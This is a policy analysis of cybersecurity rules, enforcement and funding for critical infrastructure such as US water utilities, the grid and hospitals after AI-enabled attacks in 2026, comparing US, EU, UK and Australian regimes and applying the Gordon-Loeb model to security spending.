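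A US Senate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). This would put pressure on the makers of the attacking tool but would not increase the liability of the vendor that sold the vulnerable PLC.

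### Certification when flaws appear daily

A product certificate describes one version at one time. Suppose a PLC contains 40 third-party components, and researchers publish a new flaw in each of them every two years on average, or 20 flaws a year in total. If certification takes six months, they will publish about ten before the laboratory issues the certificate, although many may not affect the PLC.

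AI has already raised that rate. The number of vulnerabilities made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Hendrix and Faler. If the number in the PLC's components also doubled, 20 would appear during the same six months.

The European standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are late. Vendors that follow an officially recognised standard are presumed to comply with the Act, and vendors of routers and VPN products need one, or an accepted equivalent, to assess their own products. The EU had recognised none by July 30, 2026, according to *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) on cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide. The Commission had proposed allowing two more months for the drafts, and one part was not due until autumn 2027, shortly before the product rules apply.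 The drafts for industrial firewalls and similar products draw heavily on IEC 62443.

The ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities could also reward vendors for not looking for them. A company that scans its firmware with a strong AI model may find 50 flaws it has to deal with before the next sale, while a competitor that doesn't scan can keep selling because it is unaware of its flaws. The duty to test regularly is meant to prevent this, but authorities will have to decide whether it now requires testing with AI tools.

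Certification is still useful for features that rarely change, such as a physical mode switch or a login that refuses factory passwords. For flaws, it makes more sense to certify how the vendor finds and repairs them, as IEC 62443-4-1 does, and then check the results. Jeff Martin of the security company Xint makes a related argument about the new FedRAMP rules in Federal News Network's *What software vendors need to know about the new FedRAMP rules* (2026). He predicts that cloud providers with the best evidence will do better than those with the shortest list of flaws. Xint stands to gain from demand for such evidence, but a utility can apply the idea at no cost by asking each bidder how many days it took to patch its last ten serious flaws. It can check some answers against public CVE records.

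## Legal duties and how they are enforced

A well-designed controller is still easy to attack if its owner connects it to the open internet and never sets a password. Rules for vendors cannot prevent that, so many governments also place security duties on operators.

### What makes a duty enforceable

A state that wants to keep pump controllers off the internet must first define which utilities its law covers, because a rule for those with more than 10,000 customers won't protect a village. The law also needs a standard that an inspector can check. Engineers can disagree about whether a plant has "reasonable security", but they can quickly test whether a controller responds to a connection from outside. Finally, someone must inspect the utilities, and those that fail must face a penalty.

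The less often a utility is inspected, the larger the fine needed to make it comply. A utility that cared only about money would comply if *p* × *F* were greater than *C*, where *p* is the yearly chance that an inspector catches a violation, *F* is the fine and *C* is the yearly cost of complying. If compliance costs $20,000 a year and an inspector comes every three years, any fine above $60,000 is enough. If an inspector comes once in 50 years, the fine has to exceed $1 million, which few small towns could pay.

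Most utility managers also care about their customers and their reputation, so the formula overstates how much a fine matters. Residents also end up paying a public utility's fines through their water bills. An order to fix the problem by a set date often makes more sense than a fine.

### Seven sets of rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the US electricity sector, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regulates pipeline security, and hospitals must comply with HIPAA, the main US health privacy law. In the EU, the 2022 NIS2 directive covers the security of essential services.

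| Rules | Who has to comply | What they must do | Who checks | Penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity (NERC and FERC) | Owners and operators of the bulk power system | Follow detailed technical standards, which are stricter for important sites | NERC's regional bodies, through regular audits | Fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day | In force, with a new monitoring standard phasing in |
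| US water | Community systems serving more than 3,300 people | Assess their risks and write an emergency plan | The utility certifies its own work, and EPA inspects some | EPA orders and fines | In force, with bills pending to add standards |
| US hospitals (HIPAA) | Health providers, insurers and contractors that handle electronic patient data | Protect the data, with some choice of methods | The health department, mostly after a breach or complaint | Fines up to about $2 million a year for repeating one violation | In force, with a stricter rule proposed in January 2025 |
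| US pipelines (TSA) | Roughly 100 companies that TSA considers critical | Achieve set results, such as segmentation, under a plan that TSA approves | TSA | Civil fines | Temporary directives since 2021, with a permanent rule proposed in November 2024 |
| EU (NIS2) | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | Manage risk in ten areas, including suppliers and backups | National authorities | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | National laws were due in October 2024, and many countries were late |
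| UK (2018 rules and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill) | Operators of essential services; the bill adds data centres, IT service companies and critical suppliers | Take "appropriate and proportionate" measures | Sector regulators | Up to £17 million; the bill raises this to 4% of turnover if that is higher | 2018 rules in force; bill introduced in November 2025, with most new duties needing further regulations |
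| Australia (Security of Critical Infrastructure Act) | Owners and operators of critical assets in 11 sectors | Run a risk programme, often based on a recognised security framework, and report on it yearly | Department of Home Affairs | Civil penalties, much smaller than Europe's | In force, and widened in 2024 |

Almost none of these rules apply to the smallest operators. Australia's law covers a water utility only if it has at least 100,000 water or sewerage connections, and Britain's 2018 rules cover suppliers serving at least 200,000 people. NIS2 generally applies to operators with at least 50 employees or about €10 million in turnover, although a country can include a smaller operator that is the only provider of an essential service. The two-person utility in Cavendish, Vermont, would fall below all of these thresholds.

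Some EU and Australian rules have no close American equivalent. Under the EU's NIS2, an organisation's senior managers must approve its security measures and can be personally liable for failures. Australia's government can direct an operator's response to a serious incident. As a last resort, it can have the Australian Signals Directorate intervene directly in the operator's systems, a power that CISA does not have over a private utility.

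The British bill covers companies that manage other organisations' IT systems. This could matter a great deal, because contractors had set up several of the networks that attackers reached in July 2026. But as introduced, the bill exempts small service companies, which may well include a firm that fits modems for a dozen towns.

Strict rules also have little effect until someone can enforce them. NIS2 is a directive, so it binds a hospital or utility only through national law. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 member states for failing to notify it of complete national laws. In January 2026, the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the directive, so some countries may have to revise laws they have just passed.

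The rules for US hospitals mainly cover patient records. They require hospitals to keep those records available but focus much less on keeping equipment such as scanners and ventilators working. A 2025 proposal would require multi-factor authentication, network segmentation and plans to restore vital systems within 72 hours.

### Audits for the grid, self-certification for water

NERC's standards divide sites into high, medium and low impact according to how much of the grid depends on them. One standard requires operators of the more important sites to check for new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a plan for reducing the risk. Auditors visit the largest grid operators about every three years, pick a sample of devices and ask for dated records. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for a company with 127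 violations.

Water utilities face a much lighter duty. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) explains that systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess the threats to their equipment, including computers, and prepare an emergency plan. They must certify to EPA that they have done both, and review the work every five years. The law sets no minimum level of security. In principle, a utility could meet the assessment requirement by recording that its controllers are reachable from the internet and still use factory passwords.

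The threshold exempts 81 percent of the country's nearly 49,500 community water systems, but the exempt systems serve only 7 percent of customers. The duty applies to the remaining systems, about 9,400, and many have neglected it. In 2024 EPA reported that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements. EPA may have inspected systems it already suspected, so the rate for the whole sector could be lower.

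EPA took at least 100 enforcement actions between 2020 and 2024, or about 20 a year, which is roughly one a year for every 470 systems that have a legal duty. By the formula above, a fine would have to exceed $9.4 million to outweigh a yearly expense of $20,000. If only 70 percent of the systems were breaking the rules, and EPA acted only against those, the fine would still have to exceed $6.6 million.

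The latest certifications for systems serving fewer than 50,000 people were due on June 30, 2026, less than four weeks before the attacks in Minnesota. The small town of Braham was exempt from the duty to assess risks, but the duty did apply to the large utility in Clayton County, Georgia. Both lost pumps, which suggests that the duty does not by itself keep intruders out.

### How EPA's 2023 plan failed

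EPA tried to require cybersecurity checks of water systems without a new law. States already inspect these systems about every three years in sanitary surveys, which cover treatment equipment and how staff run the plant. On March 3, 2023, EPA issued a memorandum that interpreted existing rules as requiring states to check the security of operational technology during these surveys or through an equivalent process. The checks would have covered small systems that the certification law leaves out.

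The attorneys general of Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa asked a federal appeals court to block the memorandum on April 17. Their main argument, as summarised by the law firm Mitchell Williams, was that EPA had made a new rule without the public notice the law requires. Opponents also argued that the Safe Drinking Water Act did not give EPA this power. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said the government was "hurting Iowa's small towns" by raising water bills, according to ASDWA's *Legal Petition for Review Filed by Three State Attorney Generals* (2023). ASDWA is the association of state drinking water officials, who would have had to carry out the checks.

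Two trade groups, the American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association, joined the case. AMWA, which represents large city utilities, warned that the plan would not improve security and could put sensitive information at risk. The court paused the memorandum on July 12 at the two trade groups' request (ASDWA's *EPA's Cybersecurity Approach on Pause Following Court Order*, 2023). EPA withdrew it in October, citing the litigation (ASDWA's *EPA Withdraws Memorandum Requiring Cybersecurity Assessments in Sanitary Surveys*, 2023), and the court never decided whether EPA had the power it claimed.

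The procedural objection was strong, because a duty that changes inspections in every state should go through public comment. The claim that inspections would achieve little is harder to accept after July 2026. By then, three years of surveys would have reached most community systems. Inspectors don't need security training to ask whether a controller still has its factory password, though they would probably have missed a modem that everyone at the utility had forgotten.

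### Proposals since the July attacks

Two Senate Democrats introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act on August 10. According to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026), EPA would write baseline standards for drinking water systems, which could vary by system size and risk. EPA would inspect a representative sample of systems each year and could order those that fell short to improve. A state could take over enforcement if it had the capacity. The bill's wastewater rules would apply only to large treatment works. Republicans and the industry have long fought such standards, according to Willson (2026) in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*.

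Sampling would measure the sector's condition well. If EPA inspected 500 randomly chosen systems, it could estimate the share with exposed controllers to within about four percentage points. But each of the 49,500 systems would have only a 1 percent chance of being inspected in any year, so the bill would probably be more useful for informing Congress about the problem than for pressuring individual towns to fix it.

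The industry prefers its own standards body. In an August 5 letter, AWWA (2026) asked congressional leaders to consider the Water Risk and Resilience Organization Establishment Act, H.R. 2594, which would create an independent, nongovernmental organisation to develop minimum cybersecurity requirements. EPA would oversee it much as FERC oversees NERC. According to the We Vote Project's *To establish a Water Risk and Resilience Organization*, the bill would cover systems serving at least 3,300 people, so Braham would still be exempt.

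An industry body would know more about utilities' equipment and budgets than EPA's lawyers do, and utilities might resist its rules less. It might also go easy on its members, so the strength of its rules would depend heavily on whether EPA could reject weak standards. The process would also be slow. The bill's text on congress.wiki gives EPA 270 days to write the rule for choosing the organisation, which would then have to draft its requirements.

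The Congressional Research Service questions how well the electricity model fits water systems. A failure on the transmission grid can spread across several states, whereas water systems mostly stand alone, so an attack on one normally affects one community. But the July attackers hit utilities in many states within days, and some of those utilities' networks shared a contractor's design. Water systems can therefore fail together even when their pipes are not connected.

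Both plans could also require utilities to hand over descriptions of their weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service warns that a central store of these documents would be a target. An inspector could reduce this risk by reading the documents at the plant and keeping only a list of required repairs.

The Water Resources Development Act of 2026 has advanced further in the Senate than the other bills. It passed its committee unanimously in July, according to WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026). Its cybersecurity provisions mainly offer grants and training, and they set no security standards. Each of these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

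States can act on their own. Shea (2026) reported in *Illinois bill would strengthen cybersecurity rules for water utilities* in late September that Illinois lawmakers were still working out the details of the bill. A state law avoids the dispute over EPA's powers, but attackers can still target towns in neighboring states.

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump's main response to AI-enabled attacks is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which he signed on June 2, 2026. The order assigns tasks to federal agencies.

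| Task | Lead | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Give priority to defending national security and military networks | Committee on National Security Systems; Pentagon | July 2 |
| Issue binding directives for civilian federal systems, expand AI-based defences, and help states and operators get security tools | Homeland Security, through CISA | July 2 |
| Set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | July 2 |
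| Look for existing grants that could fund AI tools for finding vulnerabilities | White House budget office | July 2 |
| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 |
| Create classified tests of AI models' hacking ability, and a voluntary scheme for early government access to the strongest models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 |
| Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney General | No date |

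CISA issued its directive with three-day patch deadlines eight days after the order, and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse opened twelve days late. Under the scheme for AI developers, a company could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which could include infrastructure operators. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for AI models.

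The order creates no new security duty for private operators and sets no standard, deadline or fine for them. They may partner with the clearinghouse voluntarily, and some, including "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", may receive tools. A utility cannot sue if the promised tools never arrive, because the order gives nobody a legal right to enforce it.

A president cannot impose new fines on private companies without a law from Congress. But the order does not tell agencies to make fuller use of the powers they already have, such as TSA's over pipelines or the health department's over hospitals, although it could have.

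The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises other doubts. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. Major developers could decline to join the early-access scheme. The report also notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The government can evidently compel a developer in a particular case, even though its general policy is voluntary.

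### The White House announcement of November 2026

The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026), published on November 25, describes a coordinated effort to modernise federal systems, among other aims. In *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts*, Arcand (2026) reported that a White House official said the same day that the administration was lifting limits on hiring at CISA, which planned to hire 200 "mission-critical" staff and at least 400 others. The official also said the administration would reorganise how the National Security Council and Homeland Security Council handle cyber policy, and that it expected the Justice Department and the FBI to announce a new cyber defence initiative the following week.

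These measures concern the government's own staff and organisation, and none of those reported gives private operators a new duty. The hiring figure may not be new. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told lawmakers in June that CISA should hire about 600 people, and by September about 250 had tentative offers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Even 600 hires would replace only some of the roughly 1,000 employees the agency had lost by July 2025.

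The announcement came during a change of leadership. Earlier in November, Trump had removed Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and nominated the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, who needs Senate confirmation. CISA was also not on a new White House task force on AI. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said the task force might struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. More CISA staff would help small utilities most if some were regional advisers who could visit plants.

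### Reporting incidents under CIRCIA

Congress created one broad duty for operators before the recent attacks, but it has not yet taken effect. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, will require them to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA can then warn other possible victims.

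The law left CISA to decide who must report and which incidents count. Its proposed rule of April 2024, described in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026), would apply to any organisation in the 16 critical sectors that is too large to count as a small business, and to smaller ones that meet criteria for their sector. CISA estimated that the rule would cover more than 316,000 organisations. An incident would count if it caused a substantial loss of data or systems, seriously affected safety, significantly disrupted operations, or came from a significant compromise at a supplier.

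At public meetings in June 2026, many companies asked CISA to narrow both definitions. They argued that the agency would receive too many reports of little value, since even an incident on a system unrelated to critical infrastructure could count. CISA asked them for specific wording. Some speakers also worried about sending the agency details of unrepaired vulnerabilities. The law gives operators some protection by barring regulators from basing enforcement on the contents of a report.

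Other rules have their own deadlines.

| Rule | First report due | Further reports |
|---|---|---|
| NERC | 1 hour after confirming a serious compromise | Updates within 7 days of learning more |
| TSA, pipelines | 24 hours | – |
| CIRCIA, once in effect | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | When substantial new facts emerge |
| HIPAA | Up to 60 days, for large breaches of patient data | – |
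| NIS2 | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a final report within a month |
| UK bill | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Australia | 12 hours for a significant disruption, 72 hours for lesser incidents | – |

One incident at a utility can require several reports that use different definitions, as Patrick Miller writes in AMPYX CYBER's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. CIRCIA lets an operator skip the report to CISA if it has already sent another agency substantially similar information on a similar timetable, and the two agencies have agreed to share it. The proposed rule did not name any existing report that would qualify. In September, Cairncross said the final rule had received "a lot of attention" to align it with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

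CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 to finish its cyber incident reporting rule. It sent a final version to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and the review was still pending on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Such reviews can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until the end of December. The text is not public (Wiley Connect, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*), but Cybersecurity Dive expects it to be narrower than the proposal.

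TSA's and NERC's rules already require pipeline and grid operators to report incidents to CISA. Water utilities have no equivalent duty, which is partly why nobody could say with confidence how many the July attackers had hit. Mascellino writes that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA, but that is true only of the duties CISA itself oversees.

If a private company fails to report a cyber incident under CIRCIA, CISA can demand information, issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to go to court. State and local bodies are exempt from these enforcement steps, but the law does not excuse them from reporting, and the proposed rule covered water systems serving more than 3,300 people. A town utility could thus have a duty to report and no penalty for ignoring it. Senator Schiff's office describes the exemption more broadly, saying that CIRCIA exempts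 state and town water systems, which are the vast majority. The Water Cyber Shield Act is intended to bring these utilities fully under the reporting rules.

### Paperwork, small utilities and slow rules

Supporters of mandates argue that operators bear only part of the loss from an attack, so they tend to spend too little on security. After years of voluntary advice, many industrial controllers are still connected to the internet with factory passwords. A mandate holds neighbouring utilities to the same requirements, so a manager who pays for better security no longer has to justify higher bills than the next town's.

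Critics have a point when they say that mandates reward paperwork, since an auditor can check a signed form more easily than a firewall. In 2024 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that the department's HIPAA audits had tested only 8 of 180 requirements, none of them a technical or physical safeguard. A hospital with a poorly segmented network could have passed such an audit.

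Scanning a utility's internet-facing systems from outside is a better test that can reduce this problem, and it takes little of the utility's staff time. EPA's inspector general assessed 1,062 large water systems in 2024 and found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities in 97 of them, which together served about 26.6 million people. Inspectors could then focus their visits on what a scan misses, such as forgotten modems.

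Small operators have the strongest case against a uniform rule, because a standard with 100 requirements could take up most of a two-person utility's working time. A very short list may work better for such utilities, since EPA's three immediate steps (limiting internet exposure, keeping controllers in run mode and changing default passwords) would have stopped much of what happened in July 2026. Even these steps may require money for private cellular service, and a mandate without funding would mostly lead to violations.

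Detailed rules also become outdated. NERC's two 35-day periods allow up to 70 days between a patch's release and its installation, while Australia's cyber agency warns that AI may produce an exploit within hours. New standards take years to write and put into effect. FERC ordered NERC in January 2023 to write a standard for monitoring traffic inside important control networks and approved it in June 2025. Major control centres have until October 2028 to comply, and some other sites until 2030. AI agents took less time than that to go from failing most simple hacking tasks to breaking into a hardened network.

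Generally worded duties last longer but are harder to enforce. "Appropriate and proportionate" measures can include patching within three days in 2026 and faster in 2028, but an operator and an inspector may disagree about what the words require today. In May 2021, ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the main fuel line to the US East Coast for several days. TSA's first detailed directive, that July, listed technical steps that companies said did not suit plant equipment. A year later, TSA took a middle course by replacing many of those steps with required results and letting each company propose its own methods for approval. This approach requires inspectors who understand pipelines well enough to reject a weak plan.

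### Are regulated operators safer?

Audits show that enforced standards change what operators do. FERC staff audit some grid companies themselves and have repeatedly found that most of the companies' security practices meet NERC's requirements, though they also find violations. When EPA inspected water systems, it found that most did not meet their requirements. The two results are not directly comparable, because the grid companies had far more requirements to meet and far more money to spend on meeting them.

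It is much less certain whether compliance prevents successful attacks. No cyberattack is known to have blacked out the US bulk grid, but such attacks are so rare anywhere that this proves little. In a 2025 report, ENISA rated electricity, telecommunications and banking the most mature of the sectors it compared. All three have been closely regulated for years, but they are also rich sectors that attackers have long targeted, so they might have invested heavily in security without regulation.

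Britain's 2022 review of its 2018 rules found that just over half of operators of essential services had updated or strengthened their policies and processes since the rules began. Those changes did not necessarily make their networks safer.

The best statistical evidence comes from data breach notification laws. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared US states before and after they required companies to tell customers about breaches, and found that identity theft caused by breaches fell by an average of 6.1 percent. This suggests that a duty to disclose can reduce harm somewhat even without detailed security standards, but theft of personal data is very different from an attack that shuts down physical equipment.

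EPA could use the 3,300-person threshold for American water systems to get better evidence on whether self-certification improves security. A utility serving 3,200 people is probably much like one serving 3,400, except that only the larger one has to assess its risks and certify that it has done so. If similar shares of utilities just above and just below the threshold had controllers on the open internet, self-certification would appear to do little. EPA could check this with scans and a few hundred phone calls, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

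## Who pays for hardening

Operators with a legal duty to secure a pump controller still have to find the money to pay the technician who does the work. They tend to spend less on security than would be best for the public.

### Losses the operator never pays for

When an attack stops a town's pump, the utility pays for overtime, repairs and perhaps a new controller. Residents buy bottled water, restaurants close, and a hospital may have to move patients, but those losses don't appear in the utility's accounts. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, calls the likely result "rational underinvestment". A manager who considers only the utility's own costs and benefits can calculate them correctly and still spend too little on security.

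The split may also affect what operators choose to protect. According to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026), recent attacks have forced dozens of water utilities to disconnect systems, run them by hand, or suspend billing or customer accounts. A utility that considered only its own losses might secure its billing computers first, because a billing failure cuts its income while low water pressure mostly hurts its customers.

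Customers cannot easily press a utility to spend more on security, because they don't know how much it spends now. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), a Bank of Canada paper, models firms whose clients cannot see their security spending and finds that the firms spend too little. In the model, a regulator can correct this by requiring a minimum level of spending or by shifting losses from clients to firms. Shifting losses suits a private company better than a town utility, whose customers would fund their own compensation through their water bills.

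### How much security is worth buying

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) works out how much a firm should spend to protect its information. It starts from the expected loss, which is the chance of a successful attack multiplied by the damage it would do. Spending lowers that chance, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The firm should stop when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

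In one of the two types of formula, spending *z* cuts an expected loss *E* to *E* × e^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how effective the spending is. The best amount to spend is then ln(*kE*) ÷ *k*, or nothing if *kE* is below 1. This is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. The best amount is small if security measures are very effective, because a little spending is enough, and also if they barely work, because most of the money would be wasted. The other type of formula has the same limit.

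For illustration, suppose a utility faces a 10 percent chance of an attack that would cost it $1 million and cost society, including the utility, $20 million. The utility's expected loss is $100,000, so it should spend at most about $37,000 on hardening. Society's expected loss is $2 million, which raises the ceiling to about $740,000.

The best amount to spend can be well below the ceiling, however. If security is just effective enough for the utility's best spending to reach its $37,000 ceiling, the best amount for society is $147,000, compared with a ceiling of $740,000.

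| | Best for the utility | Best for society |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $37,000 | $147,000 |
| Expected loss left for the utility | $37,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss left for everyone, including the utility | $736,000 | $37,000 |

The extra $110,000 would prevent about $700,000 in expected losses, but only $35,000 of that saving would go to the utility. The utility would therefore lose money on the extra spending, and has no financial reason to do it unless someone else pays or a law requires it. AI raises both amounts if it makes attacks more likely. Doubling the chance of an attack would raise the level of spending that is best for the utility to about $62,000.

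The Gordon-Loeb model fits a water plant only loosely. It assumes that the firm is indifferent to risk and that returns vary smoothly with spending. Gordon and Loeb also wrote that they did not intend it for public assets or catastrophic losses, so applying it to society's losses goes beyond what they designed it for. Its spending ceiling of 37 percent of the expected loss isn't universal either. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found formulas that meet the original conditions but justify spending almost 50 percent. After relaxing one technical condition, Willemson got close to 100 percent.

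Willemson's examples involve threats that enough money can remove almost completely, and some hardening measures work the same way. Once a utility unplugs an unneeded modem, for example, nobody can attack through it. Gordon and Loeb also suggested that firms might do best to protect moderately vulnerable information, since extremely vulnerable information may cost too much to secure. That advice would be wrong for a controller with a factory password, which is extremely vulnerable but very cheap to fix.

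### The cost for each customer

A small utility usually has to raise its prices to spend more, and it has few customers to share the cost. The budgets below are illustrative.

| Utility | Security budget | Connections | Yearly cost per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $50,000 | 1,300 | $38 |
| Large | $2 million | 250,000 | $8 |

Customers of small water systems often pay a lot already. Walton (2026) reports in *Broke and On Their Own* that the country's worst drinking-water problems, including contamination, broken pipes and high rates, generally occur in systems serving a few dozen to a few thousand people. Aspen Institute's *Cybersecurity on Tap* attributes chronic underfunding to utilities' dependence on local political will to raise rates. Security spending is harder to justify to voters than a new pipe because they can't see the attacks it prevents.

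Recent federal grants give some idea of what hardening costs, though the full projects may cost more than the grants. EPA awarded Lake City, Florida, $189,875 to modernise its control-room and pump-control systems, and San Diego $2.375 million to replace PLCs (EPA, 2026). San Diego's grant is less than $2 for each of its roughly 1.4 million residents. Lake City's is at most $19 per person served, because only systems serving at least 10,000 people could apply. The same project would cost about $112 per person in Braham, Minnesota, although a town of 1,700 would presumably need a simpler system.

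Costs are much larger across a whole sector. The US health department estimated that its proposed security rule for patient data would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four.

### Eight sources of money

| Source | Present sum | Who qualifies | What it may buy | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program | No new money, after about $1 billion over four years | States, which must direct 80% to local services | Planning, staff, tools and training, but not ransoms | Expired in September 2025 |
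| EPA resilience grants | $11.75 million | Public water systems serving at least 10,000 people | Protection against cyberattacks or natural hazards | One-off awards |
| Energy Department grants for small utilities | $250 million over five years | Electric cooperatives, town utilities and small private ones | Security technology and technical help | Fiscal years 2022 to 2026 |
| State revolving funds | Varies by state | Public and many private water systems | Equipment and construction, but not routine running costs | Loans of up to 30 years, or 40 in poorer communities |
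| Regulated rates | Whatever the regulator allows | Mostly investor-owned utilities | Costs the regulator considers reasonable | Until the regulator next reviews prices |
| Federal tax deductions | 21 cents per dollar spent | Profitable companies | Equipment and services | Each purchase counts once |
| Insurance | Up to the policy's limit | Operators that meet the insurer's conditions | Mostly recovery after an attack | Usually one year |
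| AI companies | Up to $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing and $35 million for open-source security | Chosen partners and open-source projects | Use of the company's models | Until the credits run out |

### Grants

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program was the broadest of these sources until it expired. Quinlan (2026), in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*, reports that the House advanced a bill to fund it through 2033, but the bill stalled in the Senate. In June, state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million to fund the program for one year. On November 2, officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing Congress to renew it, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

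Even with full funding of $300 million, dividing the $240 million local share evenly would give each of the country's roughly 90,000 local governments less than $2,700. Many states have instead used the money for "whole-of-state" strategies that also support towns, universities and businesses, according to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026). Some officials criticised the programme's matching requirements, which raised recipients' usual share of costs from 10 percent in the first year to 40 percent in the fourth. The increase is hardest on the towns that most need help.

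EPA announced its $11.75 million award on August 31, 2026, five weeks after the attacks on water systems, but the award was not a response to them. EPA had invited applications a year earlier. When it announced the award, the ten winners still had legal and administrative steps to complete. Most of the projects address hurricanes, wildfires, drought or other natural hazards. EPA's descriptions mention cybersecurity as a purpose of only two projects, Lake City's and San Diego's, which together receive 22 percent of the money.

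FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, had warned of this problem when the programme opened, saying that its terms did not guarantee that any project would fix cyber vulnerabilities. It also objected that the programme excludes systems serving fewer than 10,000 people. These make up 90 percent of the country's systems and serve about 46 million people.

Hospitals have a separate source of funding in a 2025 US law that gives states $50 billion over five years for rural health care. Cybersecurity is one of many permitted uses, so it competes for the money with doctors' pay and new clinics. In January 2025, the European Commission proposed that EU member states give smaller hospitals vouchers to spend on cybersecurity.

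### Loans and regulated prices

State revolving funds lend federal and state money to water utilities at low interest, then lend the repayments to other utilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity of the Municipal Water Sector* reports that federal drinking-water assistance can pay for security improvements. The 2021 infrastructure law added $11.7 billion to the drinking-water funds, but only for the five fiscal years that ended in September 2026.

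A loan spreads the cost over time but doesn't remove it. A utility that borrowed $200,000 for 20 years at 2 percent would repay about $12,200 a year, or about $9 a year for each of 1,300 connections. That is manageable for a new control system, but the utility can't use the loan to pay the person who maintains the system.

EPA's *Strengthening and Integrating Cybersecurity Measures into State Revolving Fund (SRF) Funded Projects* (2025) describes incentives that some states offer for security work. Arkansas cuts the interest rate by up to half a percentage point on the security parts of a project. On the $200,000 loan, this would save about $600 a year, probably too little to change a town's plans. Extra points when projects are ranked for funding may matter more, because they can help decide whether a whole project gets a loan. Georgia awards points for including security in a project, and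 Idaho awards them for building protection into the physical design. Grants or forgivable loans suit smaller jobs. Massachusetts offers water systems up to $50,000, and Oregon offers up to $20,000 for studies and assessments.

Private utilities can usually recover security costs through their rates if a state regulator approves. They generally earn a return on equipment but not on salaries, so they have a reason to prefer buying a monitoring system to hiring an analyst to read its alerts. In 2023, FERC tried to reduce this bias by letting grid companies treat some voluntary security expenses as investments, which they can recover over up to five years while earning a return.

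In England and Wales, private companies supply water, and the regulator Ofwat limits their prices every five years. A company can request money for security in its five-year plan and spread the cost across customers in a large region, whereas an American town with 1,300 connections has far fewer customers to share it.

### Tax breaks, insurance and gifts

Tax breaks don't help most of the operators with the worst shortages. A profitable manufacturer that spends $100,000 on security can deduct it and save $21,000 in federal corporate tax. A town waterworks pays no income tax, so it gains nothing from a deduction. There appears to be no federal tax credit specifically for securing critical infrastructure, and a credit wouldn't help the waterworks either unless the government paid it in cash.

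Insurance is a poor source of money for prevention, but insurers can demand that policyholders take preventive measures. Many ask applicants to use multifactor authentication (MFA) and keep offline backups. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an Illinois electronics manufacturer's policy, alleging that the company had overstated its use of MFA, and the company agreed to give up the policy. An insurer can enforce a security standard this way without an inspector, though it may check only after a claim.

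Coverage is least certain for the worst attacks. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. This exclusion probably would not apply to a stopped pump in one town, but it might apply to a long regional blackout. Many cyber policies also exclude physical damage, so an operator should check whether its policy covers replacing a wrecked motor.

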